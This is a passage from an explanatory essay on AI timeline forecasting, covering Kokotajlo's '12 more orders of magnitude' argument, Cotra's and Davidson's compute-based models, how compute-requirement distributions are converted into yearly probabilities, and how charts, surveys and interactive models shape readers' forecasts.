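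One reviewer answered with a game in which spreading the lost probability in proportion gives the wrong answer. Two coins are flipped. You score 1 if the first lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Spreading the lost 25% in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%, but the second coin has no bearing on the first. The chance of a 1 is still 50%, and all of the lost probability goes to 2. Similarly, a very low compute requirement might depend on a surprising discovery that the 12-OOM scenarios give no information about.

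The reviewer is right that proportional scaling needs a justification. Kokotajlo's better argument is that the distribution should be smooth. Someone who gives 80% to 12 OOMs but only 20% to six has to put 60% between them, and then believe that a requirement of 11 OOMs is much more likely than one of 13. Nobody understands AI well enough to distinguish those two cases so sharply. This argument rules out the narrow curve in the table, but it doesn't determine the figure for six OOMs. Carlsmith, who also answered the question, gave about 65% for 12 OOMs and 25% for six, which is a fairly flat curve.

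Asking about more than one budget is a simple improvement. Kokotajlo recommends asking about 10^29 if everyone in a group thinks 10^35 would be enough, and 10^41 if everyone doubts it. Asking each person about all three budgets would give three points on their probability curve. In the worked example, the answers would be 12%, 50% and 88%, which show the centre and much of the spread without a chart.

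### What the compute would buy

The most damaging criticism of the five projects is that they describe how people would use the compute but not what it would achieve. A reviewer who liked the question thought the examples could be reduced to one sentence saying that people would scale up language models, game-playing systems, artificial life and simulations. Skunkworks, for example, uses a trillion times more compute for engineering simulations, but the essay doesn't show which inventions would follow. The reviewer also pointed out that GPT-3's compute would have been enough for a small version of the selection process in Amp(GPT-7), with about 1,600 generations instead of 50,000. Nobody can tell whether 50,000 generations is a lot without knowing what 1,600 would achieve.

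Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more for the results, but said he had held back partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. His argument was that language models had improved predictably with scale, and the trends suggested that a model far smaller than GPT-7 would already be close to the best possible performance at predicting text. He also expected abilities such as learning from a few examples to keep growing. This is a substantive argument, but the vivid projects can add to it only for readers who accept the trends.

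Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph by considering a case small enough for people to check, the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which he estimated would cost about $3. He asked why nobody has used the method to produce a convincing worm if it works for human brains.

Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of their 302 neurons individually, while humans have far too many neurons for that. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the price would rise only to $300. Neither had studied the research on worms closely. Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph a better than even chance, though he called it the least likely of the five. Shah's method works well for any scenario of this kind, because readers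 learn more from a small version that has already failed, or that nobody has tried, than from another large number.

A project may also be limited by data rather than compute. A reader who worked in aerospace wrote that the problem in his field is often a shortage of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. Kokotajlo largely agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks.

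Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to describe directly what more effective compute would achieve, starting from AI systems that already match the best human professionals. It estimates that with each tenfold increase, developers could run three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among the people in its profession. A system equal to the 1,000th best software engineer would become equal to the 50th best. Six tenfold increases would give about 700 times as many copies, each working nearly four times as fast.

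A ranking can't measure further improvement once a system is better than everyone, so the essay also uses standard deviations of human ability, at about 1.2 per order of magnitude. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above is slightly better than the best. These comparisons give a reader a much better idea of a factor of ten than an exponent does.

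This rough estimate comes partly from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 used perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams with known human scores. The gain ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. Comparing brain size with IQ gives two to six standard deviations per OOM. Redwood Research calls the exercise speculative, and professional skill may not rise the way exam scores do.

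The larger problem with using the estimate in a required-compute chart is that it starts at the point where AI systems match the best professionals. Many people would say that transformative AI has already arrived by then, so the estimate covers the orders of magnitude beyond the requirement, not how many it takes to reach it.

### Whether vivid scenarios raise the probability

Detailed stories can make events seem more likely than they are. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though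 a suspension and an invasion together can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

Listing several ways for something to happen can have a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people about the cause of a randomly chosen death. On average, people gave natural causes a 58% chance. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The comparison is loose, because readers of Kokotajlo's list aren't asked to give each project a separate probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, also found that naming atypical examples of a category can lower people's estimates of its probability. A reader who finds simulated evolution absurd might therefore finish the essay less convinced.

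A list can also legitimately raise the estimate, because only one project has to succeed. If the five projects succeeded or failed independently, a 37% chance for each would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But they share causes of failure. If language models stop improving with scale, for instance, OmegaStar could disappoint for the same reason as Amp(GPT-7). The more the projects depend on the same assumptions, the less having five of them raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

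Kokotajlo ran a poll in the essay. He expected many answers of 50% or less and was surprised that nearly everyone agreed with him. The poll is weak evidence about the compute requirement, because the respondents chose to read the essay and had just seen five ways to succeed and none to fail. He wrote that he couldn't describe a plausible way for all five to fail, and asked readers for suggestions.

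After talking to people who disagreed, he listed several ways 10^35 FLOP could fail to be enough. The trends for language models might break, or important skills might require training with very long delays before feedback, as in Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis. Some essential ingredient might be so hard to find that even simulated evolution would miss it. He then lowered his answer from 90% to 80%. This is only one case, but it suggests asking readers to spend as long imagining how 10^35 FLOP could fail as how it could succeed before they give a number. Showing the five projects to only half of the respondents would make it possible to measure how much the scenarios affect the answers.

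## Turning compute into a probability for each year

To turn a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train transformative AI into dates, a forecaster also has to project how much effective compute the largest training run will use in each future year. If compute is the only obstacle, transformative AI arrives in the first year when that amount reaches the requirement.

Call the exponent of the requirement x, and the exponent of the effective compute available t years from now c(t). Arrival within t years means that x is no greater than c(t), so

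P(arrival within t years) = P(x ≤ c(t)) = F(c(t)),

where F is the cumulative curve over exponents. The probability-by-year curve is therefore the same cumulative curve with a relabelled horizontal axis. Each amount of compute gives way to the year when developers can first afford it. The requirement and the projection have to assume the same base year for algorithms.

The conversion is simplest when effective compute grows steadily by g OOMs a year. If it starts at an exponent of c0, then c(t) = c0 + g × t, and the wait for a requirement of x is

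t = (x − c0) / g.

Subtracting c0 only shifts the curve, but dividing by g changes its width. A standard deviation of 5 OOMs becomes ten years if compute grows by half an OOM a year, and five years if it grows by one OOM a year.

Suppose the largest run in year zero uses 10^27 effective FLOP, a round number chosen for convenience. The worked example has 5.5% of its probability below that amount. Year zero has no transformative AI, so the forecaster removes this 5.5% and scales up the rest:

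P(arrival within t years) = [F(27 + g × t) − F(27)] / [1 − F(27)].

For the remaining probability, the 10th percentile is 2.8 OOMs above the starting point, the median is 8.3 above, and the 90th percentile is 14.6 above. Dividing these distances by g gives the waits in the first two rows of the table.

| Growth in effective compute | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
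|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year (0.56 OOMs) | 5 years | 15 years | 26 years | 10% | 72% |
| 10.7-fold a year (1.03 OOMs) | 3 years | 8 years | 14 years | 24% | 99% |
| 10.7-fold for five years, then twofold | 3 years | 16 years | 36 years | 24% | 61% |

The two steady rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where Alexander compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with the growth that occurred. The actual rate is three times the expected one as a yearly multiple, but only 1.85 times as fast in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, so it roughly halves the time needed to reach a given amount of compute.

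The forecaster has to repeat the removal as time passes. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for five years and transformative AI still hasn't arrived, another 24% of the probability was on requirements that proved too low. Spreading that 24% over the higher requirements moves the median date from about year 8 to year 9.5. Without this update, an old chart still assigns probability to past years.

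### When growth slows or speeds up

The third row of the table has almost the same median as the first, but its 80% interval is 1.5 times as long. This is because effective compute reaches the low requirements quickly, then takes decades to reach the high ones after growth slows. A tenfold increase takes about a year before the slowdown and 3.3 years after it. If growth stopped at 10^37 effective FLOP, the cumulative probability would level off at 64%.

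Forecasters have good reasons to expect a slowdown at some point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents one of the main current forecasting models, mentions limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Cotra's model also included limits. According to Epoch AI's visual guide, she expected the price of computation to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and she capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

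Growth could also accelerate, because AI systems may help to design better chips and algorithms. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* makes two main changes to Cotra's framework. It includes this acceleration, and it replaces her steady growth rates with economic models in which progress depends on research spending. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thinks effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between those two points and could grow 100-fold. The 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

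If the requirement is 10^32 FLOP, useful AI research assistants appear earlier than if it were 10^40, so compute also starts to accelerate earlier. The formula therefore can't use a single projection c(t) for both cases. Davidson's model has to simulate growth separately for each requirement, which makes the resulting curve of dates harder to check by hand.

### Two ways of drawing the conversion

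Kokotajlo drew a diagram for Davidson's post that shows the distribution and the projection together. The vertical axis shows compute and the horizontal axis shows time. Coloured blocks on the vertical axis represent the probability distribution over the compute required with 2020 algorithms. Falling yellow lines show better algorithms reducing the requirement, and rising purple lines show the growing compute of the largest training run. Where a purple line meets a yellow one, the largest training run has enough compute to meet that requirement.

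The separate lines let a reader see what each trend contributes. Alexander's figure of 10.7 combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson also expected 3.6-fold growth, but in effective compute, so the match is a coincidence. The purple line rises by 0.56 OOMs a year while the yellow line falls by 0.48. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP with year-zero algorithms and the year-zero run uses 10^27, the lines meet after a little under eight years, at about 10^31.3 physical FLOP. Someone who doubts the algorithmic trend can change the slope of the yellow line and see how far the meeting point moves.

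The diagram can also show the leftover probability, as a block above the axis that no line ever reaches. Its main drawback is that readers have to add up the blocks whose lines have crossed by 2040 to find the chance of arrival by that year. This makes it more useful for explaining the method than for looking up a probability.

Cotra's report includes a chart that shows the probability of transformative AI by each year more directly, and Karnofsky reproduced it in his summary for lay readers. Several curves rise over the coming decades, each with a label beginning "Conditional on". Karnofsky tells readers that they can treat a curve's height at a given year as roughly the probability that somebody has developed transformative AI by then, and that they don't need to know what the different conditions mean.

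That advice could mislead people because these curves, like many overlaid density curves, are not scaled by their weights. The human-lifetime curve has a weight of 5%, so when it is at 90% it adds only 4.5 percentage points to Cotra's overall forecast. The long-horizon curve has a weight of 15%, so it adds 1.5 points when it is at 10%. The first curve is then nine times as high as the second but contributes only three times as much.

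The curves can be weighted and stacked here too, so that the top edge of the stack is the overall forecast. The stack would also show that Cotra's forecast can't rise above 90%, because her weights on the curves add up to only 90%.

### What a curve over years leaves out

A chart whose axis shows only years hides the growth assumptions, which can greatly affect the probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute then put the superforecasters' median predictions for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged, including the distribution over required FLOP. The model gives a 46% chance that the required compute is attainable by 2050 with Cotra's own inputs, but only 35% by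 2070 and 60% by 2100 with the superforecasters' inputs.

A forecaster who is unsure about growth can average the curves for different rates. If the two steady rates in the table are equally likely, the median wait in the worked example is about 11 years and the 80% interval is 3 to 22 years. Averaging addresses Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra entered growth as a single value, though the result's accuracy still depends on the rates used. Averaging also hides how much the curves differ, so the chart should still show them separately.

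The leftover probability is easy to overlook on a curve over years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Of the remaining 22%, 10 points are the leftover probability, and 12 are for requirements within her hypotheses that developers still couldn't afford by 2100. The curve shows both as a single gap, although waiting longer might reduce the second part and can't reduce the first.

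In the worked example, adding a leftover share of 10% makes the curve level off at 89.5% rather than 90%, because the share grows slightly when the forecaster removes the amounts of compute already tried. At 3.6-fold growth, the median wait lengthens from 15 years to 16, while the 90th percentile goes from 26 years to never.

Survey organisers can avoid this problem by asking two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports separately how likely people think artificial general intelligence is before 2100 and when they expect it if it does arrive by then. The superforecasters' medians are 80% and 2047. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2047, although group medians don't combine exactly. Quoting 2047 without the 80% makes the chance by that year look like 50%.

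A project that can afford the training run must also build the system. Cotra asked when a project might be able to obtain the necessary computation. Karnofsky points out that developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, arrange for the model to get a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. With 10.7-fold growth, a two-year delay between affording the compute and finishing the system cuts the chance of arrival within five years from 24% to 11%, but hardly changes the chance within twenty.

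There is a further delay between building the system and transforming the world with it. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. He guessed that its actual use would take about ten years to grow from a fifth of economic tasks to more than 95%, if the AI was safe to use. He expected workers, regulators and ordinary caution to slow adoption. A forecaster has to decide which of these milestones the curve describes.

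The superforecasters' inputs gave a 60% chance of affordable compute by 2100, but in the same tournament their median chance of economic growth above 15% a year by then was 2.75%. Some may have distrusted Cotra's compute requirement, and rapid growth is only one way to measure a transformation. Still, few of them seem to have believed that the economy would grow that fast soon after somebody could pay for the computation.

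The model can also make the probability too low, since developers might find a cheaper route to transformative AI before anyone can afford the training run it assumes. Cotra expected her curve to be too high over the next few years, because the model leaves out some obstacles, and too low more than 50 years ahead, because researchers would have had time to find other methods.

### The growth rates that went wrong

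Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The rounding was sensible, but the two-year change turned out to be small compared with the effect of the error in the model's estimate of algorithmic progress.

Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, implied a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this to about 30% because she thought progress would be slower towards a transformative model, which researchers could not optimise for directly as they could for a well-defined benchmark. Relative to the later estimate of a tripling every year, about a third of her error in OOMs came from this adjustment and the rest from the source.

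The tripling is itself an estimate. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its review of 2025, where it says new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Alexander's figure also comes from Epoch AI, so this is not independent confirmation.

In a February 2025 report card, Crox compares growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Alexander's account of the report card gives 10.7 and 3.6. Errors in the growth rate matter more when growth is slower. In the worked example, using 12 instead of 10.7 changes the median wait by less than half a year, while using 2.5 instead of 3.6 raises the median from 15 years to 21 and the 90th percentile from 26 years to 37.

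Alexander's and Crox's accounts also differ on what moves the date to 2030, which affects the argument about whether the biological anchors have held up. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth figures. In Crox's account, those figures alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the median compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

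Crox based the lower requirement on a judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute, so Crox could start from the compute of those systems and work upwards. The 2.5% is hard to verify, and Crox calls the lower requirement the more debatable of the two changes. On its own, it would have moved the date to 2032, further than the growth figures did.

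In the recalculation, correcting the growth rates accounts for roughly half of the shift, and the model reaches 2030 only with a much lower requirement than Davidson's. This doesn't support Alexander's view that only the growth rates were wrong. The recalculation also doesn't show that the lower requirement is right, since Crox chose it from a rough guess about existing systems.

### How forecasters reach their dates in 2026

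Most leading forecasters now start from how AI performance has improved instead of basing the compute requirement on the brain. They rely especially on measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task, usually in software, by how long it takes human experts. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half of the time.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still contains a compute requirement. It extrapolates the time horizon to the level at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and estimates the effective compute needed to reach that level. It then simulates how quickly developers get there, allowing for slower growth in compute and for AI that speeds up its own development. In most simulations, more than half of the progress comes from software rather than larger training runs. The requirement now comes from a trend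 in performance, and the first milestone is now the automation of coding, which would come before transformative AI under most definitions.

The new method has its own weak point, which is that someone has to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon will take as much extra compute as the last or progressively less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for being too sensitive to this parameter, which could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters rather than 33, which makes its assumptions easier to find but doesn't make its date more accurate.

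The AI Futures forecasters have since recognised the weakness and added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the second applies the compute formula's conversion to programmer speedup instead. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to about 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecasters have also begun to question whether a single number for training compute can still represent a system's capabilities.

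Their dates have moved several times. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Before that, the December 2025 version of the model had given later dates than the previous version, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less. The forecasters attribute more of that shift to changes in the model than to new evidence about AI. Readers who see only the dates can't tell these two causes apart. The forecasters now also state that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be too early if a government or company deliberately slowed down.

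These curves also tend to have very long tails toward later years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, put the 10th percentile for automated coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The gap between his median and 90th percentile is about ten times the gap between his 10th percentile and median. The slowdown in the worked example produces a similar shape, although Lifland also added to the tail by hand to allow for mistakes in the model.

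Cotra now works at METR and makes short-range predictions about time horizons. She wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative, ten months before they were due. Forecasts like these can be proved wrong within a year, unlike her 2020 distribution over required compute. But they don't estimate how much progress would be enough to transform the world, so they don't replace that distribution.

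### Cones and fans

A chart that projects compute into the future often shows a band that widens with time, similar to the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws around the expected path of a storm's centre. Forecasters size the cone so that about two thirds of recent storms would have stayed inside it. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes people who took the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, or paid attention only to the line down the middle.

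Both mistakes could easily happen with dates. A band from year 5 to year 26 leaves a 20% chance outside it, and people most need to prepare for the half that falls before year 5. The median line attracts attention as the storm track does. Readers might also think that a widening band on a compute chart means accelerating progress, like the people who saw a hurricane cone widen and inferred that the damage would increase.

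Drawing a set of possible paths instead of a band avoids some of this. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people who saw several possible storm tracks were less likely to think the storm was growing. However, they expected more damage at a place that happened to lie on one of the lines. A compute chart with ten sample paths could likewise make the years in which those paths cross the median requirement seem more important than they are.

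The best-known charts of this kind are the fan charts for inflation that the Bank of England introduced in 1996. Their shaded bands are darkest in the middle and fade outwards. In the version the Bank used for many years, the caption explained that if the same economic circumstances occurred 100 times, the Bank's policy committee would expect inflation to fall within the coloured area 90 times.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended in a 2024 review for the Bank of England that it stop publishing its fan charts. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios showing what would happen if important assumptions turned out differently.

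This was an expert's judgment about one institution, not an experiment. The Bank also learns the inflation rate every month, so over the years it can check whether its fans were too narrow, but nobody can check a curve for the arrival of transformative AI until it arrives. The projection of compute is more like inflation, because researchers can estimate the largest training run every year. A forecaster could reasonably draw a fan for compute, compare it with what happened, and draw the dates as two or three separate curves, each for a named growth rate. Drawing separate curves follows Bernanke's advice and would have alerted Cotra's readers to the assumption that failed.

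### Asking for a year or for a probability

A reader can use a curve over years to find the probability of arrival by a given year, or the year by which that probability reaches a given level. Both readings of the same curve must agree. In the worked example with 3.6-fold growth, the chance of arrival within 15 years is 50%, so the wait for a 50% chance is 15 years.

People who answer without a curve in front of them are less consistent. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has asked a random half of its respondents when an event will reach a given probability, and the other half how likely it is within a given number of years. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported that in 2016 researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years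 gave a median answer of 30%. Those asked for a probability consistently made later forecasts.

AI Impacts repeated the design in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* refers to "huge framing effects" in the results. The wording of the milestone mattered even more. The median year was 2047 under one definition of full automation and 2116 under another, though one might expect such similar definitions to produce similar dates. The AI Futures forecasters take this as a sign that most of the researchers hadn't thought much about the question.

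The two formats also exaggerate different disagreements. In the later years of the table's third case, the curve rises by less than one percentage point a year. Two people whose probabilities for year 40 differ by five points would then give years more than six years apart for the same probability. A survey that asks for the year of a 90% chance can therefore show a large disagreement between people who almost agree. Asking for probabilities makes their answers look similar, but the organisers must then choose the years, and respondents may take that choice as a hint about which years are plausible.

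Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking both for the year by which the chance reaches a given level and for the chance by a given year. Someone who says the chance reaches 50% in 40 years, but also gives a 30% chance within 40 years, can see the conflict and decide which answer to change. Readers can make the same check on a finished chart if it shows the chance of transformative AI arriving by a few fixed years next to the years at which that chance reaches 10%, 50% and, where the curve gets that high, 90%.

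## Interactive models that let readers set the distribution

An interactive model lets readers change an assumption they doubt and see how much the forecast dates move. They can't tell this from a printed curve alone.

Cotra published her model as a Python notebook and a set of spreadsheets. The notebook generates a distribution over training FLOP for each hypothesis, and the spreadsheets import them. The reader enters a weight for each hypothesis, the leftover probability, and the growth inputs. The growth inputs include the price of compute, the cost of the largest training run, how fast each changes, and the speed and limit of algorithmic progress. A spreadsheet then calculates the probability that the required compute is affordable by each year.

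The leftover probability has two cells, one for the start of the period and one for the end. In the version with the superforecasters' growth figures, it falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, so the curve's ceiling rises from 90% to 97%.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has four adjustable components: the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment and hardware. Readers set ranges for most of the inputs. The model draws a value from each range, calculates when effective compute passes the requirement, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. With the default settings, it is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

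Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's model, which is available at takeoffspeeds.com. The site's "playground" takes one number for the compute requirement, so readers can set a point estimate but not a distribution. Davidson's best-guess settings give human-level AI around 2040. A separate page reports a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs, with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's distributions. These runs give a median of 2043, a 10th percentile of 2029 and a 90th percentile beyond 2100, a spread that the playground doesn't show. Another page ranks the inputs by importance.

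### Which models still work

Readers can still open copies of Cotra's spreadsheet on Google Docs. Crox could still run Davidson's model in early 2025, but he found the website unsuitable for fine adjustments and used his own spreadsheets for detailed scenarios.

Epoch AI disabled the controls of the Direct Approach model when it updated its website in March 2024, but still offers the code. The page is hard to check because its text puts yearly growth in spending at 146% to 246%, while the specification at the end has values that correspond to 34% to 91%, a range that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. A reader would have to examine the code to learn which inputs produced the 57%. The page still gives 2025 as the 10th percentile, although that year has passed without transformative AI.

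*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, simulates the world economy as AI automates work, and redraws its charts when the reader changes a setting. In May 2025, Epoch AI released a tool that projects how many AI models will exceed compute thresholds such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. It forecasts how much compute developers will use, which researchers can check as new AI models appear, but not how much transformative AI would need. The most recent large model is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose website has sliders for the most influential inputs.

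### How Kokotajlo found the main disagreement

Kokotajlo spent a few months studying Cotra's report and trying different settings in her spreadsheet. He replaced her values with ones he found more plausible and noted which changes moved the forecast dates most. The largest shift came from replacing her probability distribution over required compute with his own. He then wrote his essay about 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute so that people could debate that distribution without learning the rest of the model.

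The worked example shows how this input can dominate. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median requirement was about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Moving the centre of the example's distribution from 10^35 FLOP to that figure cuts the median wait from 15 years to 8, if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Raising growth to 10.7-fold a year instead would have the same effect. The spreadsheet identified Kokotajlo's largest disagreement with Cotra, but other people may disagree mainly about another input, such as growth.

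He later recommended a similar exercise for Davidson's model, in which users change the five to ten most important inputs one at a time, skipping any they have no opinion about. He first lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. He also suggested doubling the returns to software research and narrowing the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. The model then projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by an explosive acceleration in mid-2028.

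Those dates were close to the ones in a story he had written almost two years earlier, and he had encouraged people to try to make the model match their intuitions. Doing so is a good way to discover what an intuition implies, but someone who adjusts the settings until the model returns the date they expected gains no new evidence for that date.

### Hobbhahn's settings beside Cotra's

Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* has a table that lists his changes to Cotra's model next to her original values and combines some of the weights.

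| Setting or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of algorithmic progress | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Doubling time of compute progress | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on lifetime and short horizon | 25% | 34% | 56% |
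| Weight on medium and long horizon | 45% | 52% | 30% |
| Weight on genome and evolution | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

He argued that a model might need less computation than a brain because people learn inefficiently and from little data. Lowering this setting from ten times the brain's computation to a third of the brain's computation reduces the compute requirement by at least 1.5 OOMs under the three horizon hypotheses, and by more if the smaller model also needs less data.

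The table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 16-year shift in the median, because Hobbhahn reports only the combined result. Changing one setting at a time would help, but the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. In Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, for instance, the new growth rates and the lower requirement together moved the date by less than the sum of their separate effects. A forecaster should therefore publish both the separate and combined results.

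Only one of Hobbhahn's disagreements made his dates later. He expected hardware progress to slow, but he withdrew that prediction in 2023 because he had overlooked the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips now use.

### Drawing a distribution

None of the three older models lets readers draw their own distribution over FLOP. An experiment on simpler quantities suggests that drawing one would help. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) recruited 619 adults online and showed each 100 numbers from 1 to 10, one after another, in about a minute. The numbers were supposedly on balls drawn from a very large bag. Participants then predicted what another 100 draws would look like.

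Some people built a histogram by stacking 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others answered questions about the new draws, such as what number would be on the 11th, 50th or 90th ball if the balls were ordered from smallest to largest. The researchers calculated the same percentiles from the histograms and compared both with the correct values.

| Result | Drew the distribution | Stated its percentiles |
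|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the scale from 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average share of the draws inside people's 80% range | 82% | 48% |

About 60% of the people who stated percentiles gave numbers that were out of order, which is impossible with a histogram. When Goldstein and Rothschild excluded these people, the average error was still 26% larger than with drawing. The order in which the numbers had appeared, which should not have mattered, affected stated answers about three times as much as drawn ones.

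These people were describing numbers they had just seen, on a scale with ten equal steps. Nobody has seen samples from the distribution of required compute, and its scale goes up in factors of ten, so drawing it might not make people's beliefs about it more accurate. Drawing would at least keep their probabilities consistent. A reader could place 20 balls, each worth 5%, in columns 2.5 OOMs wide, with a separate column for "no amount would be enough", so the total would always be 100%.

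Readers may also remember the forecaster's curve better if they draw their own first. In *Explaining the Gap* (2017), Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman found that people who predicted data and explained it to themselves recalled and understood it better than a comparison group. The data in those experiments had correct values, but with required compute, readers would only see how far their curve is from one forecaster's.

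### Defaults that become the forecast

Every interactive model starts with default settings, and many readers will never change them. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when people had to opt in. The study covered a single personal choice, so it can't show how strongly defaults affect a forecast with dozens of inputs.

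Even a careful user can leave a default in place. Hobbhahn changed all six of Cotra's weights, but they still add up to 90% in every version he published, which leaves her 10% for "none of these" unchanged. He may have agreed with that 10%, but readers can't tell because his table omits it.

The people who build these models often don't endorse the default results. Epoch AI warned that the output of the Direct Approach model was not its authors' overall view. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own settings give a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 for automated coding. He then adjusted these by hand to mid-2032 and 2085. A screenshot of the model would show only the earlier dates.

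Giving the six hypotheses equal weights wouldn't be a neutral default, because it would raise Cotra's evolution hypothesis from 10% to 17% and, with no probability left over, imply that some amount of compute is certain to be enough. It would be better to ask for the reader's distribution first and then show it beside the settings of two or three named forecasters.

### Inputs that readers cannot judge

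Nobody knows the right values for some inputs. The Direct Approach model needs a "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge would need than an ideal statistical judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. The default median is 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Epoch AI based these numbers partly on an internal poll and calls this perhaps the most subjective input, since no reliable data exist. A newcomer moving the slider therefore has no basis for choosing 30 over 100.

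The gap in Davidson's model is a little easier to understand. In his report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he considers values from about one to about eight orders of magnitude plausible. Showing that range beside the input would help readers see how little anyone knows about the gap.

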